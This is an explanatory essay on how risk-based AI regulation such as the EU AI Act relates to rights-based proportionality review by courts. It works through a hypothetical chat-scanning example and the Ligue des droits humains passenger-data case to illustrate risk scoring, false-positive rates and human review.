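# Reconciling risk-based and rights-based approaches in governing AI systems

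## Risk-based rules, rights-based rules and the proportionality test

Rules for artificial intelligence rest on two kinds of justification. Some aim to reduce risk, the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Under a risk-based approach, regulators set stricter rules for larger risks, usually summing the risk over everyone affected. Other rules take a rights-based approach, under which a measure must respect each person's rights or have a special justification for restricting them.

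The two justifications can conflict when a government or company oversees an AI system. Such oversight takes three main forms. User monitoring means reading or automatically scanning what people write to an AI system to detect danger or misuse. Output screening means blocking or altering what the system would otherwise produce. Capability restriction means removing an ability from a model, or limiting who may use or release a model that has it. Each can prevent serious harm, but each can also limit privacy, free expression or the freedom to run a business. Courts faced such conflicts long before AI, and many use the proportionality test, a sequence of questions for deciding whether a restriction of a right is justified.

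### Two ways to judge a chat scanner

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with 10 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious violence. The company scans everyone's chats with a tool that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

A risk regulator would estimate how much expected harm the scan removes by asking how likely the planned attacks were, how many people they would have hurt, and how much early detection lowers the odds. She would also count the harm to innocent users, but weigh it against the violence prevented. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) distinguishes two ways lawmakers can use risk, as the reason to regulate at all and as the measure of how heavy the duties should be. The EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into tiers of risk, uses it both ways.

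A court that protects rights starts from the individual user. If a company scans her private messages when she has given no cause for suspicion, lawyers call this an interference, meaning any restriction of a right, whether or not it is justified. The court asks what justifies the interference in her case, and showing that the average user barely notices the scan is not enough.

(Constitutional rights bind the state first of all, so the court would normally be examining a statute that orders or permits the company to scan. In some countries those rights reach further. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, describe a 1958 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that private law must be compatible with them too.)

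The regulator and the court would agree in many cases. Both would reject a scanner that caught almost no people planning attacks. Both would also reject scanning all chats if scanning far fewer would catch the same people, provided that the regulator counts intrusion as a harm. If the attacks were imminent and the scan very light, both might well allow it.

Risk-based and rights-based rules lead to different conclusions when some people lose a great deal while the overall outcome improves. If the police search the home of one wrongly flagged user and her employer hears about it, her loss barely changes a total taken over 10 million users and all the potential victims. Ebers (2024) argues that risk regulation in general assesses harm across a whole society, often by looking at the average citizen, and can therefore disregard even immense harm to an individual.

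Risk-based and rights-based approaches also differ over small risks. An employee who reads one user's chats out of curiosity and tells nobody adds next to nothing to any measure of social harm, but the user can still complain that the employee had no right to read them. *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, a 2021 statement by the digital-rights organisation Access Now, quotes the EU's data protection authorities, who hold that people keep their rights over their data whatever level of risk the processing creates for them.

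Risk-based and rights-based rules also treat uncertainty differently. In EU law on health and environmental hazards, the precautionary principle has justified preventive measures while the science was still uncertain, as Gasiola and colleagues recount. In a rights case, the government usually has to prove its justification, so doubt counts against the measure. If nobody knows how often talk of violence in a chat leads to violence, a precautionary regulator may switch on the scanner, while a court may require the government to produce evidence first.

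Commentators disagree about how deeply the risk-based and rights-based approaches conflict. Ebers holds that rights follow a binary logic, in which an activity is either legal or illegal, and that they are hard to reconcile with a risk-based approach. Access Now calls rights non-negotiable. But Ebers favours risk-based regulation and criticises the AI Act for trying to protect fundamental rights through it, while Access Now wants a rights-based law with outright bans. Others see less conflict. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) contends that rights in EU digital law already function in practice as tools for managing risk and balancing interests. Gasiola and colleagues think the two approaches can be aligned, because lawmakers who grade the risk of an AI system already weigh harm to rights against the system's purpose.

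For most rights, judges have to ask how intrusive a measure is and how much good it does before declaring it lawful or unlawful. Both are matters of degree, so the binary picture is accurate about the verdict but misleading about how the court reaches it.

### The test in outline

Under the test, a court first asks whether there is an interference with a right, and then whether that interference is justified. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the clause of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms that permits reasonable limits on rights, explains that a court considers justification only after finding that a measure limits a right. The burden of proof then lies with whoever defends the limit, generally the government.

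Because of this separation, a court can hold that a measure restricts a right but is still lawful. Stone Sweet and Mathews cite *R. v. Sharpe*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that a criminal prohibition on child pornography infringed the accused man's freedom of expression, but upheld it as a proportionate way to protect children. A court that reasons by categories might reach the same result by holding that such material is not protected expression. In the scanner case, the judges could find that the scanner interferes with the privacy of all 10 million users without yet deciding whether it is lawful.

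The second stage has four steps:

1. **Legal basis and legitimate aim.** Does a sufficiently clear law authorise the scan, and is preventing violence a purpose for which the state may limit rights?
2. **Suitability.** Does scanning chats actually help to prevent violence?
3. **Necessity.** Would a less intrusive measure achieve the aim as well?
4. **Balancing.** Does the gain in safety justify the loss of privacy?

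A measure has to pass every step. Jackson (2015), in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, points out that the order of the steps means judges need to weigh the government's purpose against the right only when the two genuinely conflict. If the scanner does not work, or a milder one works equally well, judges do not have to decide how much privacy a given amount of safety is worth.

Authors differ on how many steps the proportionality test has. In *Beyond the Principle of Proportionality*, Ferreres Comella counts three, because he treats the legitimate aim as part of suitability. He notes that Canadian judges usually settle under necessity many issues that German judges leave for balancing. Consistent with this, the Department of Justice Canada's guide lists only one case, *R. v. K.R.J.*, in which the Supreme Court found that a measure passed every earlier step and failed the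 last.

De Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in modern regulatory states confused about priorities*, is more sceptical. He argues that European judges like the test's vocabulary but often do not follow its structure. He also argues that when judgments ignore the sequence, as many do, scholars dismiss them as badly reasoned instead of treating them as evidence of what courts do. If he is right, a government cannot count on a court to take the four questions in order or to answer each separately. The sequence is still useful to anyone designing a measure like the scanner, because each step calls for different evidence.

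### From Prussian police law to the EU Charter

The proportionality test began as a limit on the police, a term that in the German states of the late eighteenth century covered nearly everything the state did for public welfare and order. Stone Sweet and Mathews trace the idea to jurists such as Carl Gottlieb Svarez, who told the Prussian crown prince in his lectures that the state could demand a sacrifice from an individual only for a weightier good of the whole. Unless the difference in weight was obvious, Svarez added, freedom had to prevail. He also drafted the Prussian General Law of 1794, which made it the job of the police to take "the necessary measures" for public peace, security and order.

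Almost a century later, judges turned the word "necessary" into a constraint. Two 1886 decisions of Prussia's Higher Administrative Court show how. In one, the police had ordered a landowner to remove a post at the edge of his land because passers-by might hurt themselves on it. The court ruled that lighting the post after dark would protect the public well enough. In the other, the police had closed a shop whose owner distributed brandy without a licence, and the court found that closure was more drastic than enforcing the licence rule required. The legal scholar Fritz Fleiner later summarized the principle as "the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons", a line German lawyers still know.

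This early doctrine was mainly a necessity test. In a 1953 dissertation, Rupprecht Krauss pointed out that under a test of necessity alone, a negligible public interest could justify a severe intrusion if no milder means would serve it. For example, if the scanner's sole purpose were to catch users who break a minor rule of the chatbot, and scanning every chat were the only way to catch them, the scanning would pass. Krauss therefore wanted judges to take the further step of weighing the aim against the intrusion. The Federal Constitutional Court adopted such a step in its 1958 pharmacy judgment, about a Bavarian law that regulated drug stores and so restricted the freedom to choose an occupation. It was the first judgment in which the court treated necessity and balancing as separate elements. By 1968 the court was calling proportionality a standard for all state action, although the German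 constitution does not mention the principle.

From Germany the test spread across Europe and to Canada, South Africa and Israel, among others. The Canadian version comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). The prosecution had charged David Oakes with possessing a narcotic for the purpose of trafficking. A federal statute treated anyone who possessed narcotics as a trafficker unless he proved otherwise. The court held that this rule infringed the right to be presumed innocent, and then asked whether the infringement was justified. It found that curbing the drug trade was an important enough aim. But the rule failed the suitability step, which Canadian lawyers call rational connection, because it was irrational to infer an intention to traffic from possession of a small amount. People who see a scanner's flag may make a similar inference, from words in a chat to an intention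 to commit violence.

Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (2012 version) sets out the proportionality test explicitly. It permits a limitation of a right only if the limitation is "provided for by law" and respects the essence of the right. Subject to proportionality, the limitation must also be necessary and "genuinely meet" an objective of general interest or the need to protect the rights of others. The rights of others matter in the scanner case because the people whom the planners intend to attack have rights too.

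### Limitable rights, absolute rights and the essence of a right

Proportionality applies only to rights that the law allows the state to restrict, which includes most rights. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, protects private life and correspondence but allows restrictions that have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". De Hert contrasts this with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view of rights as trumps over ordinary policy. Dworkin accepted balancing where one person's right conflicts with another's, but not between an individual and the government. There he allowed restrictions only on special grounds, such as preventing a catastrophe or addressing a clear and substantial risk. The size of a risk therefore matters even on this stricter view, but as a threshold that must be met before the government may restrict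 a right at all.

An absolute right is one that no gain can justify restricting. The standard example is the right not to be tortured. Ferreres Comella uses Spanish law to show that a right's importance does not determine whether it is absolute. The constitution protects life, yet the law may permit killing in self-defence. The constitution also requires the police to bring an arrested person before a judge or release them within 72 hours, and this rule has no exceptions, even though being held for a fourth day is a lesser harm than being killed.

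In *Saadi v Italy* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights refused to balance the absolute right not to be ill-treated against a danger to the public. Italy wanted to deport a man it considered dangerous, although he risked ill-treatment in the receiving country. The British government intervened to argue that judges should weigh that risk against the danger he posed if he stayed. The court called the argument "misconceived" because the two can only be assessed independently of each other. Judges still have to decide how real the risk of ill-treatment is, but the threat to the public, however grave, does not count against it.

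Judges can still end up balancing when they define what a right covers. Strasbourg Observers (2026), a blog about the European Court of Human Rights, describes a British extradition case, *Wellington*, decided some months after *Saadi*. One judge reasoned that a punishment considered inhuman and degrading in a domestic case need not be considered so in an extradition case. Two of his colleagues disagreed, citing *Saadi*.

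The essence of a right is the core of an otherwise limitable right, and Article 52(1) forbids any measure to remove it. The best-known example is *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a decision that had let companies transfer personal data from the EU to the United States. According to *Preserving the essence of fundamental rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter*, the judges found that the decision deprived the rights to private life and to judicial protection of their essence, rather than only infringing them. They reasoned that a law giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of privacy.

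A finding of that kind would settle the matter for the chat scanner, regardless of how many planners it caught. But an automatic scan by a company is not obviously the same as generalised access by the state, and a court that saw a difference would go on to consider suitability, necessity and balancing.

### Levels of scrutiny in the United States

American courts mostly do not use the full sequence. They sort rights into classes, each with a fixed level of scrutiny (strict, intermediate or minimal). Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding level, a law is upheld only if it is narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest. Much of this overlaps with the proportionality test, since "compelling interest" concerns the aim and "narrowly tailored" is close to necessity. The main difference is in the last step, because American judges, Ferreres Comella explains, do not normally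 weigh gain against loss in the individual case. They consider the weight of the right and of the public interest earlier and more abstractly, when they choose the level of scrutiny and examine the government's purpose.

Part of the reason is a bad experience with a risk-based formula. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders against a free-speech challenge. Four justices asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified restricting speech. This test combines severity with probability, which is essentially how the AI Act defines risk. Jackson describes *Dennis* as a negative precedent that helped push later American judges towards categorical rules that would leave them less discretion. She argues that structured proportionality differs from formulas that measure net social good because it gives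 priority to the right, puts the burden of justification on the government, and tests the aim and the means before any weighing takes place.

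## How risk-based AI law measures harm to rights

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is meant to protect rights by grading risk. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and ...". Under the *Dennis* formula, the same two factors determined when a danger to the public justified restricting a right. The AI Act instead counts damage to rights as a danger, alongside damage to health and safety, and restricts the companies that might cause such damage.

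An engineer can estimate how often a faulty heater will burn someone and how badly. It is less obvious how to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm to privacy, non-discrimination or the right to a fair trial, which all count as fundamental rights under the Act.

### Tiers, bans and exceptions

The Act's highest risk category covers practices that Article 5 bans because lawmakers considered their risk unacceptable. Companies may sell systems in the next category, high-risk, only if they meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in hiring, education, policing, migration and the courts. For chatbots and image generators, the Act mostly requires transparency, such as making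 clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and leaves nearly everything else unregulated.

Most accounts describe four tiers of risk. Gasiola and colleagues count three, because legal scholars have argued that the transparency group is not a separate tier.

The bans are not absolute, unlike the ban on torture. Article 5 forbids employers to use AI that infers their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public places, except in cases such as a terrorist threat. Some bans also depend on how likely harm is. For example, a system that exploits a person's age or disability is banned only if it causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to.

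In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company whose system was not meant for this can avoid the bans by having reasonable and adequate safeguards. In the preamble, lawmakers apply a brief proportionality test. They accept that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but state that the bans have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, are "closely tailored", respect the essence of both rights and are proportionate. They call the harm to victims severe but do not estimate its probability.

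AI systems intended for the uses listed in Annex III are presumed to be high-risk. Under Article 6(3), however, the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) may conclude that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, which exempts it from the high-risk requirements. The Act describes four situations that support this conclusion. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions tools that find duplicates in a dataset and tools that improve the language of a text. A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption. The provider makes the decision itself, but it must document its assessment before selling the system, enter the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request.

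### What applies in late 2026

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, by more than a year for Annex III and by a year for Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for general-purpose models and the transparency duties kept their dates. Two guides to the amended Act, FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, cover both.

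| Rules | Start date |
| --- | --- |
| Original Article 5 bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for existing generators that must mark their output) |
| Two new bans | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including Article 6(3) | 2 December 2027 |
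| High-risk rules for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026 the bans bind companies, but most of the rules that would make a company assess the risk to rights in a particular case have not yet taken effect. The delayed rules cover classification under Article 6(3), risk management and fundamental rights impact assessments, which are written assessments of how a system may affect people's rights. Even after these rules take effect, most high-risk systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Arguments about how companies will score risks to rights under these rules are therefore still predictions.

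### From a definition to a number

Neither the European Commission's impact assessment for the Act nor its later guidelines contain a method for calculating risk, according to Gasiola and colleagues. They start with the simplest candidate, expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

For each possible harmful event E, the assessor multiplies the probability, P(E), by the severity, s(E), and then adds up the results.

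The answer can depend on what counts as an event. Take the chat scanner again, and suppose that it produces its roughly 10,000 wrong flags over a year. Suppose also that one wrong flag in 10,000 leads the police to search the user's home, and that each user has 100 conversations a year. Then:

- the probability that a given conversation leads to a wrongful search is one in a billion;
- the probability that a given user suffers one during the year is one in ten million;
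- the probability that at least one innocent user suffers one during the year is about 63%.

All three figures describe the same scanner, and most of the discrepancy disappears if the assessor multiplies each probability by the number of conversations or users. A billion conversations at one in a billion each give one expected search a year, as do ten million users at one in ten million each. An assessor who rates the probability of a single event as "low" and stops there misses this total. Gasiola and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where each post may do a user's mental health very little harm while the total harm is large.

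The assessor must also choose how to estimate the probability of a harm that has never occurred in the records. One school of statistics would put it at zero, while another would start from a prior estimate and keep it above zero. A cautious regulator could instead use the highest probability that the data do not rule out. If a company checks 1,000 conversations and finds no harmful ones, its best estimate from the count alone is zero, but the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 0.3%, or three million harmful conversations in a billion.

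Severity is harder still to measure because it has no agreed unit. The Commission said in its impact assessment that it could not quantify the effect on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Courts sometimes do assign a monetary value to an infringement, as in *Bindl v Commission*, where EU judges awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that sum compensates one person's loss in one case, and it would be odd to infer that the Commission may transfer anyone's data whenever it gains more than €400 by doing so. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead of assigning them monetary values. This avoids the need for a unit, but the expected-risk formula multiplies severity by probability, which only makes sense if the distances between ranks are meaningful.

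Even when the figures are accurate, expected risk can make a rare catastrophe look minor. Suppose one AI system has a 50% chance each year of causing harm worth 100 points, and another has a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm worth a million points. Multiplying probability by harm gives the first a score of 50 and the second a score of 10. If the threshold for high risk is 20, the regulator will supervise the first system and ignore the second, although the second could do 10,000 times as much harm.

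### Severity first

Gasiola and colleagues conclude that "risk" in the Act cannot mean expected risk alone, because the Act bans some practices however improbable the harm. On their severity-first reading, the regulator asks how badly a system could affect people's rights, and considers probability only for systems above some threshold of severity. Article 5 and Annex III record the lawmakers' judgments about severity, and Article 6(3) lets a provider show that harm is improbable in its own case.

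Whether an assessor considers severity or probability first can change which system gets examined. In the example above, an assessor who starts with severity and sets the threshold at 1,000 points will examine the second system and drop the first. An assessor who starts with probability and sets the threshold at 1% will examine the first and drop the second.

This severity-first reading fits the Act better than expected risk does, though not perfectly, since the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities already includes a likelihood test. It also brings risk assessment closer to how courts think about rights. A wrongful search is severe for the person whose home the police enter, and an assessor who considers severity first has to recognise that before averaging the harm across ten million users.

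But probability is still considered afterwards, which means choosing between one in a billion and 63%. Under this approach, damage to the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose, yet a very low probability of that damage may still move the system from the banned tier to the high-risk one. That is difficult to reconcile with the EU Charter's protection of the essence of a right, because a user who loses the core of her right to privacy has lost it completely, even if she is the only one in ten million.

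Gasiola and colleagues combine the severity-first reading with two rounds of balancing. Lawmakers first weigh the harm to rights against the purpose of the system. Gasiola and colleagues use this step to explain why emotion recognition can be lawful for medical reasons. Lawmakers then weigh the remaining risk against the burden regulation would place on companies and authorities, and choose the lightest tier that reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

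In the second round, the Act applies proportionality for the benefit of companies. A court case about the scanner would concern interference with a user's privacy. When lawmakers choose a tier, the interference is the regulation itself, which restricts the company's freedom to conduct its business. Ebers links the Act's promise of "proportionate" rules to Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, which limits EU action to what is necessary. A tier can be proportionate in this sense, because its rules are no heavier than the risk warrants, even if a system within it interferes disproportionately with someone's rights.

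### Risk hacking

Because so many choices are open, Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks the interpretation that gives its system the lowest score. The scanner's provider could define the event as a single conversation. It could keep few records, so that it never observes a harm and reports a probability of zero. Or it could use the low end of a confidence interval, arguing that this avoids unnecessary regulation. It could do any of these without making a false statement. The provider has a strong incentive to do so because it classifies its own system, and a successful argument under Article 6(3) frees it from the high-risk requirements.

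The proposed remedy is to require estimates under several interpretations. In the scanner case, the provider would have to report the figure per conversation, per user and for the whole year. This would make it much harder to choose only the most favorable figure. It would help less with missing records unless regulators also required companies to look for harm, because a company with no data could report zero for all three figures.

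### Adding a proportionality test to the score

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, propose scoring a system in a concrete setting and then checking the result with a proportionality test. Working from a draft of the Act, they objected that fixed lists treat a system as equally dangerous wherever people use it. They want a system to be able to fall into any of the four tiers, depending on the scenario.

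One approach builds a scenario from four factors borrowed from research on climate risk: the hazard, what is exposed to it, how vulnerable the exposed people are, and what safeguards already exist. Its example is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

The hazards include poor training data and a model whose workings nobody can inspect. Defendants, equality and the right to a defence are all exposed to these hazards. Poverty and ethnicity can make defendants more vulnerable, as can judges who do not understand the data. A rule that bars the tool from using postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic background, would count as an existing safeguard. The factors interact. For example, lawyers are much more likely to spot and correct biased data if they can see how the tool reaches its result.

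The assessor then looks up the tier in a grid with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood. A harm of the highest severity counts only as limited risk if its likelihood is below 20%, even though a 15% chance of such a harm is enormous. A light harm counts as high risk if its likelihood is above 60%. The severity-first reading is meant to avoid this weakness. Novelli and colleagues accept that others might fill in the cells differently.

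The tier from the grid is provisional. Novelli and colleagues next apply suitability, necessity and balancing, as the legal theorist Robert Alexy formulates them. For the balancing they use a simplified version of his weight formula:

Weight = (interference × abstract weight of the value the AI serves) ÷ (importance of protection × abstract weight of the value at risk)

"Interference" means how far the rules of the chosen tier limit the value the AI system serves. A ban scores 16, the high-risk tier 4, the limited-risk tier 2 and the minimal-risk tier 1. "Importance of protection" depends on how great the risk is in the scenario and uses the same four scores.

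For the reoffending tool, the value served is public safety and the value at risk is the principle that criminal punishment requires personal guilt. Novelli and colleagues give a ban 16 for interference and set the other three inputs at 4, so the weight is (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4. They treat any result between 1 and 4 as acceptable, so the ban stands. (The final Act is narrower than the draft they used. It bans predictions of crime only if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits.)

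A weight of 4 means that, on these scores, the ban harms public safety four times as much as it benefits the competing principle. Novelli and colleagues accept this because they follow a British rule for dangerous industries, under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the sacrifice is "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. They would regard the tier as too lenient if the weight were below 1.

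Changing one rating can reverse the result. If the assessor rates the importance of protection at 2 instead of 4, the weight doubles to 8 and the ban becomes disproportionate. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fix compulsory numbers for EU rights in advance, and say that assessors could compare the inputs without numbers. For simplicity, they also leave out the part of Alexy's formula that deals with the reliability of the evidence, which is a considerable omission for AI, where the evidence is often thin.

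Their method requires the assessor to name the values on both sides, which a risk score alone does not. But like the second round of balancing described by Gasiola and colleagues, it tests whether the regulation is too strict or too lenient. A judge would still have to decide whether the court may use the tool on a particular defendant.

### The dispute over whether rights fit on a scale

Some critics think better formulas cannot solve the problem. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) argue that the AI Act protects human rights less effectively because it departs from the rights-based model of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Both have worked for Access Now, and their argument continues the organisation's earlier campaign.

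Access Now particularly objected to the idea that safeguards can always reduce a risk to a tolerable level. The systems it wanted banned included remote biometric identification and software that guesses a person's gender from their face, which it considered incompatible with human rights however well they work. It wanted developers of all other systems to show, through a human rights impact assessment, that their systems do not violate rights.

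Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, examine the same tension within the GDPR, which also requires companies to consider risk. In a passage that Ebers quotes, they accept that rights violations can differ in culpability, scale and magnitude, but argue that ranking them "on a sliding scale from trivial to serious" is problematic.

This objection is too broad if it covers interferences with rights as well as violations. Gasiola and colleagues cite rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice measured how serious an interference was to decide whether it was proportionate. The objection is stronger against Article 9 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. This is normal safety engineering for a machine that occasionally injures its operator. But when a hiring tool occasionally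 rejects a woman because she is a woman, calling the remaining risk acceptable sounds as if the law had approved some discrimination in advance.

Under the Act, an "acceptable" residual risk means that the company may sell the tool, but it does not make the discrimination lawful. EU data protection law and other laws that protect individuals also apply, so the rejected applicant can still sue. Critics can fairly say, however, that a regulator who has accepted the residual risk has less reason to look for the applicants it harms, and that those applicants may never find out why they lost the job.

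Ebers shares the critics' doubts about protecting rights in this way, but still favours risk-based regulation, because it directs scarce resources to the most dangerous uses. In his view the Act is not risk-based enough. (He acknowledges support for the paper from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association.)

Ebers criticizes the AI Act for not weighing benefits against risks. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the device's benefits outweigh it. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same for a diagnostic system that is more accurate than its rivals but harder to explain.

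Gasiola and colleagues disagree with this view because they think the exceptions to Article 5 take benefits into account. Both descriptions are partly right. Lawmakers considered benefits when they wrote the lists, and the Commission has to consider them when it changes Annex III, but a provider that relies on Article 6(3) has to show that its system's risk is low, and the system's benefits don't count. This matters less in practice than Ebers suggests, because a high-risk system is still a lawful product. Benefits matter most when a system would otherwise be banned, and the Act does make exceptions to its bans for some valuable purposes.

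Ebers's other main complaint is the lack of evidence behind the law's risk categories. The Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and relied heavily on public consultations. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then added bans and high-risk uses with little or no justification. Ebers calls the resulting categories largely arbitrary and wants the Commission to use its powers to revise them based on data.

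Vargas and De Gregorio offer a different explanation. They argue that EU risk regulation in digital policy has moved away from its roots in scientific evidence and towards constitutional values such as fundamental rights and democracy. If so, the lack of data results partly from lawmakers' aims.

Evidence should decide much of what belongs in Annex III, because researchers can measure how often a hiring tool discriminates or a scanner flags innocent people. Evidence is less useful for judging the ban on software that reads workers' emotions. Data might show that the software is often wrong, which would be one reason to ban it, but accurate software would reveal even more about workers' feelings to their employer.

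## Suitability: whether a measure reduces the risk

Judges also consider a system's error rate at the suitability step of the proportionality test, where they ask whether a measure helps to achieve its aim. If the aim is to reduce a risk, the measure has to make the harm less likely or less severe.

This test is usually easy to pass, because a measure only has to make some contribution to its aim. Laws occasionally fail it, as the Canadian drug statute did in *Oakes*, but most have at least some connection with their purpose.

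### The airline passenger case

*Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 21 June 2022, shows how many errors a screening system can make and still pass the suitability test. A Belgian association had challenged the Belgian law implementing the PNR Directive, a 2016 EU law on passenger name records, the files airlines create when someone books a flight. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid.

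Under the directive, airlines send these files to a passenger information unit in each country. A file can include the passenger's name, itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage and travelling companions. The directive covers all flights between the EU and the rest of the world, and member states may add flights within the EU. Before each flight arrives or departs, a computer compares every file with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", patterns that officials associate with terrorism or serious crime. The European Commission's (2020) review of the directive gives examples such as a booking through a travel agency that traffickers use, or luggage that does not fit the length of the stay.

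The Court called the interference with privacy "undeniably serious" because the system assesses everyone who flies, including people nobody suspects. It did not find that the system removed the essence of the right, since the files mainly concern air travel and the directive prohibits the use of sensitive data such as religion or health.

The system also made many mistakes. In paragraph 106, the Court noted that human reviewers had found the automated matches to be wrong for at least five out of six people identified in 2018 and 2019, a figure that comes from the Commission's review. In 2018 the system flagged 0.25% of passengers, and reviewers passed on 0.04% to the police or other authorities. In 2019 the figures were 0.59% and 0.11%. Reviewers therefore rejected about 84% of flags in 2018 and 81% in 2019, and the 2019 share is slightly less than five in six.

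These percentages include only the flags that reviewers rejected. Some of the passengers whose data reached the authorities were presumably innocent too, so the true share of wrong flags could be higher.

The Court accepted that missed suspects and wrong matches could limit the system's suitability, but held that they did not make it unsuitable for "contributing" to the fight against terrorism and serious crime. It relied on the Commission's statement that automated processing had already identified passengers who presented a risk. It added that, given the number of wrong matches, suitability "essentially depends" on proper checks by people afterwards.

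### Why most flags are wrong

Wrong flags usually outnumber correct ones when a system searches a large population for a few people. The share of flags that are correct depends on three numbers:

- the base rate, b, which is the share of the population that the search is meant to find;
- the detection rate, d, which is the share of those people whom the system flags;
- the false-positive rate, f, which is the share of everyone else whom the system flags.

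As a proportion of everyone scanned, correct flags make up b × d and wrong flags make up (1 − b) × f. So:

Share of flags that are correct = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

For the chat scanner, b is 100 in 10 million (0.00001), d is 0.9 and f is 0.001. The scanner flags 90 of the 100 planners. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 users, or about 10,000 people. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 flags (0.9%) are correct.

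Catching more planners would barely help, because fewer than 1% of the scanner's flags would be correct even if it caught all 100. For half of its flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about nine in a million.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a flagged user still has only about a one in 112 chance of being a planner. Reading that rate as a 99.9% chance that a flagged user is dangerous is the base-rate fallacy. The scanner is still useful, because a random user's chance of being a planner is one in 100,000, and a flagged user's is nearly 900 times higher. It narrows the search from 10 million people to 10,090. By the Court's standard, that probably contributes to the aim, provided that somebody can act on the flags in time.

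If the reviewers were right, the passenger system wrongly flagged about 0.48% of all passengers in 2019, nearly five times the scanner's false-positive rate. But 81% of its flags were wrong, compared with 99% of the scanner's. This share is lower because the base rate is higher: the system looks for fugitives, drug couriers and traffickers as well as terrorists, and reviewers forwarded about one passenger in 900. A regulator who hears that a system has a "low error rate" should therefore ask whether few innocent people are flagged or few flags are wrong.

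### Human review as a safeguard

Under the Court's rules for the human check, staff in the passenger information unit must examine every match individually. They may pass a match on only if the check leaves grounds for a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime and they have no reason to believe that the result is discriminatory. Member states must give them clear and objective criteria, and the units must keep records. The police and other authorities may not make a decision that seriously affects someone based on the automated result alone.

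The Court also required that passengers be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to sue. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads this passage as creating a duty to notify passengers, and points out that this duty appears nowhere in the directive's text. The system passed the Court's review partly because the judges added safeguards to it.

Suppose the chatbot company also uses human reviewers, who remove 95% of the wrong flags and keep every correct one. About 500 wrong flags remain alongside the 90 correct ones, so roughly 85% of the remaining flags are wrong. Even after review, the scanner's figure is therefore close to the passenger system's figure before review.

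The result also depends on how many of a company's users are planning violence, which no company knows. The table varies that number and keeps everything else the same.

| Planners among 10 million users | Correct flags | Share of flags correct before review | Share correct after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 90 | 0.9% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 8.3% | 64% |

With 10 planners, the company would pass on about 56 innocent users for every real planner. With 1,000, most of the people it passed on would be planners, even though the scanner and the reviewers are equally good in both cases.

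Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula (*Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains*, Verfassungsblog, 2023) criticise the Court for never saying how many false positives are too many. They report that the base-rate fallacy came up at the hearing but the judges did not address it. They doubt that procedural safeguards can save a system that is almost mathematically certain to have very high error rates. The digital-rights network EDRi argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that an error rate above 80% should have been enough to show that the system was unsuitable. EDRi adds that if the Court can call such a rate "some margin of error", there are no real limits as long as somebody reviews the matches.

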